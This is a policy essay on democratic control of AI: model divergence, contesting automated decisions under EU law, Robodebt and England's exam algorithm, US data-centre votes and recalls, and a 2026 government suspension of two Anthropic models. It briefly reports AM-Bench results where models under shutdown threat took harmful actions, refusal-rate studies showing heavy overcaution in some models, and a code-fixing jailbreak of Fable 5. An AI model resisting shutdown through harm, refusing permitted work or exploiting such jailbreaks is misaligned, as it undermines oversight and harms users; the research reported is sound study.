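Language models often disagree when studies test for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to favour one legitimate value over another, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Over 220,000 of the requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced divergence among most of them. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to put efficiency first. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Some of the disagreements were also between models from the same developer.

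Models differ much more in what they refuse to do. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models. The least restrictive model refused 0.1% of the time and the most restrictive 94.6%. The developer predicted refusal, but the developer's country did not. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models. A laboratory that objected to those refusals could get a very different result by changing supplier.

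The evidence on political questions is mixed. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between systems from six developers and scripted users, who first revealed a randomly assigned political identity. When users asked about abortion, OpenAI's system took a position and adapted it to each user, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking. Timoneda also found that one version of Grok adapted to liberal users on abortion but a later version did not. A customer who chooses a replacement for its behaviour may therefore find that an update has changed that behaviour.

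Models also differ in how they behave when they can act on their own. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers in 35 simulated workplaces, where each model faced a threat to its goals, such as a planned shutdown, and had an opportunity to respond harmfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never took the harmful option. Two Gemini models took it most often, and the researchers report a gap of 62 percentage points.

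Customers would learn more about a replacement by testing it than by reading its developer's published rules. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against the rulebooks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for their own systems. After allowing for the difficulty of each rulebook, they could not detect that models followed their own developer's rulebook better than the other's. GPT-4o, now an old model, broke 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's rulebook.

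So the AI market resembles a class-rule regime in its models' general values and ideas, but not in their refusals, their handling of contested politics or their conduct under pressure. And to people like the city's S-first voters, who want staff rather than AI to do the work, all AI suppliers are alike in the respect that matters.

New developers could widen the choice. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes national models whose guiding principles the public would help to write, which would offer a different kind of competition from another private company. But a new developer's model may still resemble existing ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or training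 on other models' output, may explain some of the similarity they found. A new model trained on the leading models' output could inherit the traits that made people want an alternative.

### Leaving a supplier and removing it

When a user exits, for example by switching to an assistant that will buy them meat, the first developer still serves everyone else. A public decision to remove a system also binds the people who want to keep it. An agency that cancels a contract falls between these two cases, because it removes the system for everyone the agency deals with, but the developer keeps its other customers.

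Users can leave an AI company quickly and in large numbers. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use, the Pentagon dropped it and turned to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app jumped by 295% on 28 February, and Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). By June, ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% as Gemini and Claude gained (Miranda, 2026, *ChatGPT se desploma y pierde millones de usuarios*), though the boycott may not have been the main cause. Losses on that scale give a company a reason to listen to its users. But the users who left had no vote on the military contract, and neither did the people the military might use the system against.

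Exit is weakest when the person harmed is not the customer. A job applicant doesn't choose the software that screens applications, and can only try another employer. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants. If their systems make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If the systems all make the same mistakes, it is one in ten. Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' mistakes overlapped substantially, including in a dataset of résumés, and that the overlap tended to be greater between more accurate models. An employer that switches to a better model might therefore keep rejecting the same people.

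Exit also fails to protect people from a customer who wants to do harm. When models differ, a biologist can switch away from an overcautious one, but a would-be poisoner can also switch away from a properly cautious one. Weidener and colleagues included 15 requests that every model ought to refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those. The victims of an attack can't prevent it by cancelling their subscriptions. A limit that protects them works only if the other suppliers keep it too, so the public has reason to want the alternatives to be alike in this respect.

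## Can people contest the decisions AI makes about them?

If a city's AI system wrongly refuses a family housing, the family can't switch to another provider, and the voters whom the system serves well may never vote to replace it. An appeal is more useful to the family because they can file one without anyone else's support.

The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of democracy around people in this position. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. He considers power arbitrary when nothing forces whoever holds it to take into account the interests of the person subject to it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree, because nothing prevents the master from turning cruel.

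Elections alone don't solve this problem. A single vote has to cover thousands of separate decisions, so a government can win easily while its power over a few hundred housing applicants remains arbitrary. Pettit concludes that people must also be able to challenge particular decisions. Voting gives citizens a role in lawmaking something like an author's, and contestation adds the role of an editor, who doesn't write the text but can object to a line in it.

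Pettit asks only that a complaint get a fair hearing, by standards the challenger can accept, not that it succeed. A challenger who loses can then blame bad luck instead of another person's ill will.

### What a challenge needs

The family can contest a decision only if the city tells it that a decision has been made and that an AI system played a part. Otherwise the family may assume that the waiting list was full. It also needs the reasons, so that it knows what to dispute, and a reviewer who is independent of the housing office and the supplier. The reviewer must be able to change the result and repair the harm.

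Reasons are the hardest of these for AI to supply. Abiri says this is because even experts struggle to follow the statistical methods and because companies keep their systems secret. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri would accept substitutes, such as published principles for what the system will and won't do. These would help people judge the system in general, but the family couldn't use them to find out that its recorded income is wrong.

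More information is not always better. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) borrow a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. An agency can hide something by publishing so much that nobody finds it. They conclude that an explanation should fit into people's lives and give them something they can do.

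Researchers have proposed ways to build contestability into AI systems. *Two Means to an End Goal*, which draws on interviews with 14 experts in AI regulation and design, lists control over input data, requests for revision and outside audits. It also describes Regulation by Design, which uses technology to make some violations impossible. The city's software could, for instance, block any refusal letter that lacked reasons and instructions for appealing. A harder problem is that most current AI systems can't revise their decisions in response to an objection. If a housing officer corrects one family's result, the system may make the same mistake with the next family.

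None of this requires a popular will. The reviewer asks whether the city applied its rules correctly to one family. There can be no majority cycle because the reviewer has only two options, to uphold the refusal or set it aside.

But the reviewer does need a standard to judge by, and Pettit appeals to interests that people share and can openly acknowledge. That works well for a mistyped income but less well for a claim of discrimination between districts, where people disagree about what counts as discrimination and the reviewer has to choose a standard for them.

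A panel of reviewers can also face a discursive dilemma, like the voters who disagreed about speed, human reading and new staff. Suppose a tribunal must find for the family if the system used the wrong income and the error changed the result. Its three members disagree:

| Member | Was the income wrong? | Would such an error change the result? | Should the family win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
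| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

The family wins if the tribunal votes on each question separately but loses if it votes on the result. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts. Contestation therefore avoids majority cycles but can still run into this other problem with combining opinions. The problem is smaller here because a legal system can fix the voting method in advance and let a higher court correct the tribunal.

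### Rights under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known right against automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

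The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. A bank could say its staff made the decision, and the agency that scored the customer could say it had only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds organisations even if nobody objects.

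In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information included a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

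In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, dropped the change. The Council agreed its position on the wider GDPR reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). But negotiations on the final law could not begin until the European Parliament settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 therefore remained in force.

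Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, which is the organisation using the system. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. To claim it, a person must show several things:

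- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and public benefits. Critical infrastructure is on the list, but Article 86 excludes it.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the explanation.

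Because of the last condition, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no such right.

The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is uncertain. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, which postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change Article 86, so the right seems to have begun on 2 August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

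Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended law, a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the systems they use into line. If the city installed K this year and left it unchanged, a refused family might struggle to rely on Article 86 for most of the decade.

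Here is how the two laws supply what a challenger needs:

| Requirement | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Organisations must disclose that they make solely automated decisions | Deployers must tell people that they are using a high-risk system, but only from December 2027 |
| Reasons | The procedure and principles actually used | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Independent reviewer | A data protection authority or a court | A market surveillance authority takes complaints but doesn't rehear individual decisions |
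| Remedy | A human can change the decision, and a court can award compensation | No right to a new decision |

The human who intervenes under Article 22 of the GDPR may work for the organisation that made the decision, so getting an independent review can require a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. The AI Act offers individuals even less. It gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions, but they must use another law to challenge those decisions. Authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall under the Act, but someone whose application was refused can't make them reopen the case.

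### England's exam grades and Australia's Robodebt

Two government schemes show how much contestability depends on the people affected. Both applied a formula to very large numbers of people, though neither used machine learning.

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to fit those rankings to each school's past results. A brilliant pupil could lose a top grade because earlier pupils at the school had done poorly. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, and this exemption tended to favour private schools.

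Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had assigned. Pupils protested in the streets, lawyers prepared challenges and members of Parliament heard from angry parents. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and let pupils have the grades their teachers had assigned. Individual appeals had almost nothing to do with this decision. On 15 August Ofqual had published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it withdrew them the same day.

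Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits in Australia, began in 2015 and lasted more than four years. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe a debt that didn't exist. The government expected people to disprove such debts themselves, often with payslips from years before. According to the Federal Court, which approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

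People could appeal against Robodebt, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against these rulings or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people who received debt notices were unlikely to know about them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, and the case ended without a ruling on averaging. The government didn't concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

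Timing explains part of the difference. Pupils across England received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their friends' grades and their teachers' estimates. Robodebt's letters arrived over several years, and each seemed to concern one person's mistake. Many recipients were poor, and some were ashamed to owe the government money. Pupils also had schools and parents to speak for them, and the start of the university year gave ministers a deadline.

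Seeing one another's cases helps isolated people, but it may not be enough. Amazon's Mechanical Turk had kept its workers from sharing information about the people who hired them. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that Turkopticon, a website for these workers, exposed bad employers and helped workers act together for better jobs. In early 2017, Australian volunteers began collecting Robodebt stories on a similar site, #NotMyDebt, but the scheme continued for nearly three more years. People with a government debt can't switch to another government the way a worker who reads about a bad employer can turn down the next job.

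The exam algorithm was also easier to abandon than Robodebt. Teachers' estimates were ready to replace it, while the Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt in its budgets. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. But people could appeal against Robodebt throughout, which suggests that a right to appeal doesn't reliably indicate how long a harmful system will last.

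### How often people appeal

American health insurance has unusually good data on appeals. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older people at public expense and often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, found that these insurers refused about 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against about 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed about 81% of those. So only about 9% of all refusals were at least partly reversed. In the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, people appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the refusals they reviewed on appeal.

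People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some reversals happen because a doctor has since sent in a missing document, so we can't infer that 81% of all refusals were mistakes. Still, more than a few of the patients who didn't appeal would probably have won.

These figures don't separate decisions made with algorithms from those made without them, but other evidence shows that insurers use automation. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims for refusal, and that its doctors signed off on over 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A human signature may add little protection when reviews are that short. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict cut short the care of elderly patients. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

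Low appeal rates leave errors uncorrected and also weaken deterrence. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment, and the patient has an 11.5% chance of appealing and would always win. If the insurer then only has to pay for the treatment, its expected cost is $115 instead of $1,000. Losing an appeal would have to cost it nearly $8,700 before the refusal stopped being profitable. Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often than average, and an insurer may worry about its reputation, so the real incentive to refuse is weaker. But an appeal that gives people only what they were owed still does little to discourage wrongful refusals.

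### Why people feel they lose control

Being able to appeal may also affect how people feel about a government that uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits along with a risk: that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control from 1 to 7.

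Descriptions of AI's benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. The paragraph about contestation raised the sense of lost control much further, to 5.36, and lowered trust below its level in the human version. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

The warnings about dependence and secrecy had almost the same effect as the one about contestation, with both reaching 5.43. People may care about all three equally, or any worrying paragraph might have had the same effect. The experiment shows that people feel less in control when they learn that they can't contest AI decisions. It didn't include a version in which people could easily appeal and often won, so it doesn't show whether a good appeals system would restore their sense of control.

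### When the complaint is about the system

An appeal is normally about whether the system treated one person correctly, not about the system itself. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could cancel a debt but could not end the scheme. The experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* warned that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with people's rights. Abiri wants remedies that correct the rules as well as the results, and pooled reports like those Dai and colleagues propose could help achieve this.

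Courts sometimes stop a whole system, usually when someone challenges its legal basis. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to privacy. The claimants, who included civil rights groups and a trade union, didn't have to show that SyRI had made a mistake about any particular person. Amato's case had a similar effect in Australia because it concerned averaging, a method the government had used on everyone.

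A lawsuit of this kind can still succeed only if the system breaks a law. The city's S-first voters want staff to decide housing applications even if K is lawful and accurate. If K correctly refuses an application from one of these voters, a fair tribunal will uphold the refusal without considering the voter's objection to using AI at all.

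## Who can block or withdraw an AI system today?

The S-first voters in the housing example object to the use of AI as such, so they need a way to keep a system out or remove it. Americans saw two powers of roughly this kind used in 2026. Residents of dozens of towns voted against data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. In June, a letter from officials in Washington led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The residents' votes gave them power only over the buildings, while the officials had power over the models and used it without a public vote.

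### The votes on data centres

McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, gives the count kept by Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections. By 13 November voters had decided 47 local measures, and 46 of the results limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Forty-one of the votes took place on 3 November. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists those results, which fall into these groups:

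| What voters did on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved new rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused permission or negotiating terms for a particular site | 6 |
| Took a position against data centres in an advisory vote | 9 |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large developments | 1 |

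The nine advisory votes had no legal force, so 31 of the 40 results against data centres were binding.

A score of 46 out of 47 is weaker evidence of national opinion than it seems. Of the 38 measures that Byrne (2026) counted in September in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Petitions succeed where opponents have organised, and a town that is happy with its data centre has no reason to hold a vote.

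Wilmington, Ohio, shows how such a veto works. The city had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a $6 billion data centre. Residents could force a referendum by collecting 1,122 signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast there in the last election for governor. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, they filed 1,529 on 20 March. On 3 November a few thousand voters defeated all four rezonings, blocking the project before it could be built.

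The Wilmington vote also avoided the voting paradoxes. Each question had two answers, and everybody knew that a "no" would leave the land's old zoning in place. The residents didn't need to agree about what else to do with the land, or about AI.

Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, faced a less clear choice. In July their council agreed to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a Serverfarm data centre, and residents gathered 425 signatures against each of the two ordinances. But the referendums concerned only the financing, and construction had already begun, so opponents had to guess whether the company would abandon the data centre without the bonds. On 1 December voters approved the bonds (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That brought the year's total to 49 measures, three of which had gone in favour of data centres. Hollis, Maine, votes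 on a moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on 15 December.

The other exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected rules requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large projects by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the rules would not have applied to the data centre the town had already approved. The mayor, who opposed the rules, objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centres. His objection is consistent with Riker's view that a vote can settle a question without revealing what the public wanted.

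Many petitions never lead to a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 signatures when they needed about 5,000. In Marana, Arizona, opponents collected a similar number, but the town clerk rejected the petitions because they lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, 700 people signed a petition against a data centre ordinance they thought too weak, and the council repealed the ordinance itself. The mayor explained that the council could re-enact it at its next meeting, whereas waiting for a referendum would have suspended it for five months.

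### The recall in Independence

Where residents can't block a project, they can sometimes remove the officials who approved it. In the United States, a recall election lets voters do this before an official's term ends. Bonatesta (2026), in *Recalls hit a record high this year*, counted 33 recall efforts over data centres in the first half of 2026, aimed at 58 officials in seven states.

One of those efforts began in Independence, Missouri, after residents failed to get a veto. In March the city council voted 5 to 2 for more than $6 billion in tax breaks for a data centre, costing about $150 billion, planned by Nebius, a Dutch AI infrastructure company. On 3 March opponents filed a petition for a referendum. Two days later the city replied that its charter didn't allow one on this subject, and on 25 March a judge agreed.

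The opponents then turned to the council members. In April two of the five who had voted yes lost elections, one for re-election to the council and one for mayor. A third, John Perkins, had a term that ran until June 2028, so residents of his district filed a recall petition that month. The local television reporter Isabella Ledonne quotes their complaint that Perkins had "failed to adequately represent his constituents" by supporting the project. Palmer (2026) reported in *Independence Councilman John Perkins to face recall vote after successful petition* that they had enough signatures by 10 June. In early July the council set the recall election for 1 September.

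Perkins lost, with 68% of about 1,650 voters in favour of the recall. It was the first time voters had recalled a member of the city's council. But KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026) also reports that construction of the data centre was already under way. The council adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data centre applications, but the City of Independence says it does not apply to the Nebius project.

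So the recall did not change the decision that provoked it, and its value lies in what other councils learn from it. Three of the five members who voted yes lost an election within six months, and council members elsewhere who want to stay in office will probably notice. In terms of the deterrence condition, voting for an unpopular data centre now seems to raise the chance of removal a good deal, at least where opponents are as well organised as they were in Independence.

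Whether that is a good use of a recall depends on what removal is for. According to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*, Perkins argued that a disagreement over one issue shouldn't be enough to unseat an official. The argument has some merit, because nearly everyone condemns bribery but reasonable people disagree about whether a data centre's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Officials who fear a recall over each such dispute may avoid decisions that are good for the city in the long run. But Riker's liberalism requires that voters be able to dismiss an official, and it doesn't limit their reasons for doing so.

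Some recall laws limit the grounds for removing an official. In Festus, another Missouri city, residents gathered enough signatures to recall the mayor and three council members who supported a $6 billion data centre. The council kept the recalls off the ballot because the petitions didn't accuse anybody of unlawful conduct. In Lyon Township, Michigan, the petitions against all seven trustees cited a pay rise the trustees had given themselves, though the organisers said their real reason was a data centre.

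Recalls also rarely succeed. Voters had removed only 8% of the officials named in recall efforts of all kinds in the first half of the year, though many of those efforts were still going on.

### Can a state or Congress undo the votes?

American towns get their powers from their states, and a state legislature can usually pass a law that overrides a local one. Some state constitutions protect local self-government, but the protection has limits. Ohio's constitution lets cities make their own regulations only if these don't conflict with the state's general laws.

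The best precedent for a voters' veto comes from oil and gas extraction. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing inside their city. The following May, Texas enacted a law that took this power away from cities, and Denton's council repealed the ban in June, about seven months after the vote.

Congress could override towns and states, because its power to regulate interstate commerce is broad and federal law prevails over state law. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, local authorities still decide where mobile phone masts go, but they can't refuse one because of the environmental effects of radio emissions that meet federal limits. Congress could similarly let towns choose the sites of data centres but forbid them to keep data centres out altogether.

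Courts can intervene before a vote. Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026) reports that a Kansas county court ordered Emporia to hold a vote on a data center ban, but suspended the ban's legal effect whatever the result. Voters approved it anyway. Courts can also help petitioners. Ohio's Supreme Court ordered Trenton's city council to put a proposed ban to a vote.

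State politics could also strengthen the local veto. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would ban any data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts of power, which would make it hard to pressure a town into accepting one. Its supporters needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July and fell short, and no state voted on data centres in 2026. According to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the Ohio supporters now hope for a vote in November 2027, and an initiative in Massachusetts could reach the ballot in 2028.

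### What a vote against a data centre reaches

A town can refuse land for a data center. Depending on its powers, it can also refuse tax breaks or set conditions on electricity and water. Many of the voters were worried about these issues. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger about utility costs and pollution.

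But the town has no say over which models a company builds or what they do. A data centre can run many models, each of which can also run elsewhere. If Wilmington's voters had been worried about AI that rejects job applicants unfairly, their vote would not have helped the applicants. The company that wanted to build there can look for another town and run the same model there.

Local vetoes could still affect AI as a whole if enough places used them. Developers need a great deal of computing power to train large models and serve many customers, so a shortage of data-centre sites would raise their costs and might slow them down. This would be a blunt way to govern AI, since any slowdown would affect medical and surveillance models alike. It would probably favour companies that already had their data centres, and it would move some construction abroad, where the voters behind the vetoes have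 no influence.

A vote on a data centre lets voters veto a building that some AI systems would have used, but not an AI system, its controllers or its regulators. Among the powers that Americans exercised directly over AI in 2026, this veto had the clearest results.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using the two models. The ban applied both abroad and in the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

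CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic announced the same day that, to be sure of complying, it would have to disable both models for everyone. It didn't explain why, though the likely reason is that an AI company knows its customers' email addresses and payment details but not their nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers regained access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around 30 June, after about eighteen days.

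The government cited national security but gave no details of its concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. This one involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A model that can find flaws to fix them may also help someone exploit them. The government had described the evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

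Anthropic objected that the technique, which it had seen demonstrated, uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic accepted that somebody probably would one day, and it relied on monitoring to catch attacks when safeguards failed. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

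This account comes from a company that was losing business by the hour. The government might fairly have argued that if officials knew of a technique that worked, publishing it would have handed it to attackers. Officials could also switch the models back on if they turned out to be wrong, but they could not undo the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. When a mistaken shutdown would do less harm than waiting too long, it can make sense to shut a system down before investigating.

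These reasons don't explain the whole order. Officials can keep a technique from the public and still describe it in full to the company that has to fix it. The directive also restricted access by nationality rather than by how dangerous a person was. A Canadian engineer on Anthropic's safety staff would have lost access to Fable 5, while an American criminal could have kept using it if Anthropic had been able to tell its customers apart by nationality. An attacker could also have switched to a rival model, if Anthropic was right that such models could do the same work.

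The legal basis is uncertain too. Anthropic mentions "national security authorities" but no particular law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, treats the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on exports with both civilian and military uses, lets the government require a licence before sensitive technology reaches a foreigner, even one inside the United States. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. The Act also exempts these decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face.

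Even under that Act, a foreigner's use of a hosted model may not count as an export. The model's files stay on the provider's computers, and the customer receives only answers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing remote computing capacity, since the provider sent customers no software or technology. Lawyers could argue that access to a powerful model is different. But Anthropic complied at once, so the order took effect before any court could consider the point.

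The procedure was poor by the standards for a fair challenge in Pettit's theory. Anthropic had notice but no written reasons, and it had to persuade the same government that had issued the order. The Pentagon had dropped Anthropic in February over the company's limits on military use, so the lack of reasons gave people grounds to wonder about the motive. Anthropic didn't deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and several bills before Congress would create one.

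The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model out of use on the day it decides to, even when hundreds of millions of people have access to it, as Anthropic said of Fable 5. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would have been much harder to cut off.

It is harder to call this a popular veto. The officials who sent the letter answer to the president, and American voters can remove a president at an election, so under Riker's theory the order was the act of a removable government. But the threat of removal was weak. President Trump can't run again in 2028 because the US Constitution limits presidents to two election victories. Congress can impeach a president and voters can punish the president's party, but neither is likely over the loss of a chatbot for eighteen days. An official who expects no consequences for a mistaken order has little reason to check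 the evidence carefully.

### The European Union's powers

The EU has written its powers into the AI Act, which distinguishes between a general-purpose model, such as the one underlying Claude, and an AI system, which is a product that someone builds with a model or by other means. It also distinguishes three ways to take either of them away from users. To restrict a product is to limit its availability. To withdraw it is to stop it from reaching new customers. To recall it is to get it back from the organisations that use it, or to disable it there. (This has nothing to do with recalling a council member.)

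Different bodies hold these powers for systems and for models:

| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Usually a market surveillance authority in one member state | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| First step | The authority evaluates the system and can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most | The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the company |
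| If the company doesn't comply | The authority can ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country | The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

One country's regulator can start a process that removes an AI system from the EU market of about 450 million people. The regulator must notify the Commission and the other member states of its decision. If none of them objects within three months, the other member states must take similar measures. If one does object, the Commission decides whether the original measure was justified.

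The Act also requires much of what was missing in June. An authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this step in an emergency. If officials really did know of a dangerous jailbreak, ten working days would be a long wait, so much depends on how readily they would declare an emergency.

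Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. A national authority normally orders a withdrawal because a system breaks the Act's rules, so until then it can act mostly against practices the Act bans outright, such as some forms of social scoring, and against breaches of a few other duties. The Commission can already enforce most duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, although models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

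In early December 2026 the powers were four months old, and there was no well-known case of a European authority using them to force a model or system off the market. European regulators have more experience with data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after publishing more information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data and adding an age check.

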